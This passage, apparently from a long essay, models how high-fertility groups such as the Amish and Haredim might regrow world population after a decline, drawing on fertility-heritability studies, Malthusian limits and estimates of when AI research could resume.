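The Amish have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of those children join the church as adults. The table assumes 27-year generations and a starting population of 400,000.

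| Children per woman | Share who stay | Size of next generation | Doubling time | Years to reach eight billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 85% | 2.43 times | 21 years | 300 |
| 5 | 85% | 2.02 times | 27 years | 380 |
| 4 | 85% | 1.62 times | 39 years | 560 |
| 3 | 85% | 1.21 times | 96 years | 1,380 |
| 5 | 60% | 1.43 times | 52 years | 750 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.95 times | never | never |

The group can lose many members and still grow. With five children per woman, it shrinks only if fewer than 42% of those children stay, and with three, only if fewer than 70% do.

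We can also estimate how far world population would fall first. Suppose it peaks at ten billion in thirty years and then halves every sixty years, while one group of 400,000 keeps growing.

| Group doubles every | World population is lowest | Population then | Group reaches eight billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 years | in 203 years | 1.8 billion | in 286 years |
| 25 years | in 244 years | 1.2 billion | in 357 years |
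| 40 years | in 349 years | 0.4 billion | in 572 years |

In the first row, the group has no visible effect on world population for well over a century, and then becomes half of it within 227 years. Several such groups together would end the decline sooner.

### Whether the large families would last

These calculations assume that birth rates stay constant for centuries, which no group has managed in modern conditions. The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are the best test because they are numerous and live in a modern economy. The *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) puts their population in Israel at 1.45 million and its growth at 4.2% a year. At that rate it doubles every 17 years, faster than the Amish population.

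But Haredi fertility in Israel fell from 7.5 children per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023. Ynetnews' *One in eight Israelis is Haredi; decline in birth rates continues* reports another estimate of 6.1, the lowest in 43 years. The Taub Center, an Israeli research institute, expects completed Haredi fertility to drop to 4.3 by the end of the 2030s, based on how many children women now in their twenties are having.

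Small changes in assumptions decide whether the Haredim would eventually replace the rest of the world's population. If 90% of children stay and fertility remains at 4.3, the group doubles every 31 years. If fertility instead keeps falling by one child every 18 years, as it has since 2003–2005, growth would end around 2100 with a population of about eight million, or somewhat more because of population momentum.

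Departures have mattered less so far. Pew Research Center found that 94% of Israeli Jews raised Haredi were still Haredi. The Israel Democracy Institute estimates that about 3,000 young people leave each year, compared with roughly 35,000 children in each Haredi school year group, and it expects that number of departures to rise. The rate has changed before. The Times of Israel's *Not an issue of faith, but rather of lifestyle* reports that about 13% of Haredim born between 1957 and 1961 left, and that leaving became harder after the community closed itself off in the 1970s. Amish retention rose from below 80% in the 1930s to 90% in 2000, according to a case study cited in The American Spectator's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*.

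Other groups in Israel show how quickly a lead in fertility can disappear. Weinreb (2025) reports in *Israel 2025* that fertility fell by about 30% in twenty years among both Muslim and Druze women. Compared with Jewish women, Muslim women now have about 0.4 fewer children, at 2.7, and Druze women have about half as many. The Druze accept no converts and discourage marriage to outsiders, so closed membership alone doesn't preserve large families. Hanson could reply that the Druze share schools, workplaces and the army with other Israelis, and that his argument is about that kind of contact.

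Another objection, from a reader of Hanson's post, is that the United States couldn't hold 300 million people living in small rural communities as the Amish do. The Amish would have to move to cities, where contact with outsiders would lower their fertility. If they doubled every 20 years, they would reach 300 million in about 190 years. By then the rest of the population might have halved two or three times, leaving a lot of cheap farmland. That would weaken the objection, though many Amish already work outside farming.

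### Why fertility might rise without isolated groups

Some researchers expect fertility to recover even in the general population, because people from large families make up more of each generation. Suppose half of all women have one child and half have three, so the average is two. Three quarters of the children come from the larger families. If every daughter had as many children as her mother, the next generation of women would average 2.5 children.

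Real daughters resemble their mothers much less closely. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, allow for this with an equation from animal breeding. The change in average fertility over a generation is

*h*² × (*θ* − *f*),

where *f* is average fertility, *θ* is the average number of children in the families that children come from, and *h*² is heritability, the share of the variation in family size that is due to genes. Estimates for modern populations mostly run from 0.2 to 0.4, and Collins and Page use 0.3. They assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, for which *θ* is always exactly one more than *f*. Fertility in countries that have completed the demographic transition therefore rises by 0.3 children every generation, whatever its starting level.

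Putting this into the UN's 2017 projections raised world fertility in 2100 from 1.82 to 2.21 and world population from 11.3 to 12.4 billion. It would also nearly eliminate Hanson's pause. In his central case, fertility starts at 1.48 and would return to replacement in about two generations. Population would fall by only about 30% before growing again.

That is probably much too fast. The next generation's average depends on how many more children people have for each extra sibling they grew up with. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* puts this at about 4%, or 0.08 children where the average is two. With 0.08 instead of 0.3, the recovery from 1.48 to replacement would take about eight generations, or more than 200 years. Fertility has also kept falling since Collins and Page wrote. They acknowledge that new ways of life could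 delay the rise, and their model leaves out any that appear after its data end.

Hanson, in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, finds it suspicious that selection should begin to matter now when it didn't rescue ancient Greece or Rome. Collins and Page answer this in their paper. Studies of populations that had not yet undergone the demographic transition found the heritability of fertility was close to zero, so selection had little to act on. Contraception and new attitudes may have made inherited differences in the wish for children matter more. Hanson's other example, the steady fall in fertility over the last few centuries, is harder to explain. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that any cultural explanation must show how culture can keep outweighing selection, whose effects build up every generation.

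### New ways of life and imperfect inheritance

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models that contest between culture and inheritance in two versions, which the Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014) explains. In the first, each person inherits a preference for a large or a small family, but can follow it only if at least one of several randomly chosen role models already lives that way. At the start, almost everyone has a large family, although most would prefer a small one. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) puts that share at 80%.

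In the model, once a few people have small families, others copy them and fertility drops. But people who want small families have fewer children to inherit that preference, so people who want large families eventually outnumber them. The researchers ran the model for 25 generations, equivalent to about 750 years.

In the second version, new ways of life keep appearing and children can differ from their parents. Fertility still falls and then rises, but not to its original level. Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility can last only if a culture keeps inventing new reasons to have few children. Modern societies have done that for two centuries, through changes such as schooling, careers and contraception, but a society with almost no innovation might not. An innovation pause might therefore help to end the low fertility that caused it, although ideas about how to live could keep changing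 without scientific research or economic growth.

Both versions leave out governments, mass media and limits on resources, and their generations don't overlap. They are more useful for showing what a recovery depends on than for predicting when one would happen.

Arenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, show that a high-fertility group needn't rescue the population at all. In their simplest model, women of a high-fertility type have *n* daughters each, a share *p* of the daughters stay that type, and nobody joins from outside. The group, and eventually the whole population, shrinks if

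*n* × *p* < 1.

They also give an example in which people can switch between high and low fertility in either direction. High-fertility women average 1.2 daughters, 80% of whom are also high-fertility. Low-fertility women average 0.33 daughters, a quarter of whom switch to high fertility. The population declines even though mothers and daughters resemble each other closely.

In this example, each generation is in the long run 98.7% as large as the last, so the population would take more than 1,500 years to halve. The Amish are far from meeting the condition for decline. Amish women have about 2.4 daughters each, and at least 85% of those daughters stay, so *n* × *p* is about two.

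Arenberg and colleagues argue more convincingly that *n* itself is falling. They compared women born between 1950 and 1989 in 48 mostly developing countries and found that the number of children women had by age 30 fell in all but two. It also fell in all sixteen groups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, education and place of residence. Among American women, completed fertility fell by about 20% between those born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, for both religious and non-religious women.

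These are averages over very large groups, and a recovery needs only one small group that keeps having large families. There are few candidates, though, and the Haredi figures suggest that even such a group's birth rate can fall. A recovery still seems more likely than permanent decline, because any group that did keep its large families would have centuries to grow. The recovery could easily take 500 years instead of 300.

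### Whether Malthusian limits would return

Malthusian limits wouldn't appear during the population decline, when each person would have more land every year. They could return only after a high-fertility group had refilled the world, and only if that group kept growing, innovation stayed slow, and the available technology limited how much food or energy the world could produce.

A population that doubles every 20 years grows by 3.5% a year. Productivity would have to rise by about 0.8% a year to keep incomes from falling, according to the formula in the first section with a land share of 0.22. This is faster than it rose in England during the Industrial Revolution. With no innovation, incomes would halve in about 90 years at that land share, or in about 40 years at a share of 0.5.

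The exact number of people the world can support hardly affects when the population reaches that limit. If the limit were eighty billion instead of eight billion, a population doubling every 20 years would reach it 66 years later.

Population growth would have to stop eventually, and living standards would depend heavily on how it stopped. If women kept having five children, population would level off only when fewer than half of those children survived to adulthood. If people responded to scarce land by marrying later or having fewer children, population could level off at a much higher income. A culture that treats large families as a religious duty could therefore end up poorer than preindustrial England.

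Some evidence suggests that such cultures tolerate poverty. Cahaner and Malach report that a third of Haredi families were poor in 2023, compared with 14% of other Jewish families in Israel, and their fertility is still about three times as high. But the Haredim benefit from modern medicine and state support that other people largely pay for, and other people can't keep doing so once the Haredim are most of the population. Tercatin's *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* reports an estimate that Israel's output could fall by 10% if they don't integrate. A group might have to change its way of life, and perhaps its family size, long before it ran out of land.

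Losing technology would lower the ceiling. In the Malthusian model, the largest population that can live at subsistence is proportional to

*A*^(1/*α*),

where *A* is productivity and *α* is land's share. In the valley from the first section, where *α* is one half, losing a fifth of productivity lowers the ceiling by 36%. At a share of 0.22, it lowers the ceiling by 64%, from eight billion people to under three billion. Modern harvests need factory-made fertiliser, bred seeds and machinery, so a society that could no longer make these would reach its limit much sooner.

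*Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing* models a similar danger. In the model, the land can support more people as knowledge accumulates. When each generation passes on everything it knows, growing knowledge keeps population high even as natural resources run down, so the society would be in trouble if that growth merely stopped. Our society may be partly in that position, since it relies on fuels and ores that get harder to extract.

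By the same formula, if renewed innovation doubled productivity in the valley, the valley could support four times as many people. The third condition will almost certainly hold eventually if the other two do, but those two are doubtful. Fertility has fallen in nearly every group that became urban and educated, and billions of people would probably have some new ideas even in a culture that discouraged them. If innovation does pause, the chance that this leads to a long period of near-subsistence incomes is perhaps one in four.

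### How AI research could resume

Hanson's formula can be extended to the recovery. Suppose human-level AI needs eighty years' worth of innovation, slightly more than the shrinking world would ever complete in his central case. Suppose also that a group of 400,000 doubles every 20 years, output per person stays constant, and nobody loses any knowledge.

| Innovation by the growing group | Human-level AI arrives | Size of the group then |
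| --- | --- | --- |
| As much per unit of output as today | in about 293 years | 10 billion |
| A tenth as much | in about 358 years | 97 billion |
| A tenth as much, and growth stops at ten billion | in about 525 years | 10 billion |

The group's attitude to innovation matters more here than its growth rate. A population of 97 billion might be impossible to feed, in which case the last row is more realistic. Even so, a large population that innovated very little would eventually develop human-level AI or brain emulation.

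The most doubtful assumption is that nobody loses any knowledge. On Hanson's formula, the latest 24 years' worth of innovation takes as much output as all earlier innovation combined, so recovering even that much without records would take a lot of output.

Hanson doubts that hidden archives would work. In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, he imagines people scattering data chips around the world, with entertainment on them to tempt future readers, and expects religious authorities to find and destroy the chips. He notes that medieval monks chose which Roman manuscripts to copy and probably discarded useful ones that offended them. He suggests identifying the parts of our knowledge that these groups would value for their own purposes, separating them from what the groups dislike, and making them simple and cheap enough to try on a small scale.

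This suits medicine, crop breeding and mathematics much better than AI. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, easy to copy but useless without a computer to run it. Much of the skill of making advanced chips is in the heads of workers at a few enormous factories. If those factories closed for a century, a society would probably have to start with simpler chips and work up again, even with good records. It would also need reliable electricity, and someone would have to recopy the stored data every few decades because disks and memory chips decay.

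The other requirement would be researchers. Only 16% of Haredi boys take any school-leaving exams, against 86% of pupils in Israel's other Jewish schools, and Amish children normally leave school at about fourteen. But these groups differ and change over time. Cahaner and Malach report that the number of Haredi students in higher education has quadrupled since 2010, and that 69% of Haredim use the internet, up from 28% in 2008. A branch of such a group that accepted science would have an advantage in trade and defence over one that didn't.

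More schooling might also bring the low birth rates back. Colleran describes models in which a taste for education makes small families more common, because pupils learn from teachers and classmates as well as their parents. Hanson expects the culture of any group that replaced us to drift again unless the group found a way to prevent it. A recovering society might therefore have only a few generations of rapid innovation before its population began to shrink.

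If the growing group doubled every 20 years, the old society would still have about a billion people when the group matched it in size. The group could learn from living experts if the old society's universities, libraries and at least one complete chip industry were still working then. A billion people is a much smaller market than today's, so governments might have to subsidize unprofitable chip factories to keep the industry going.
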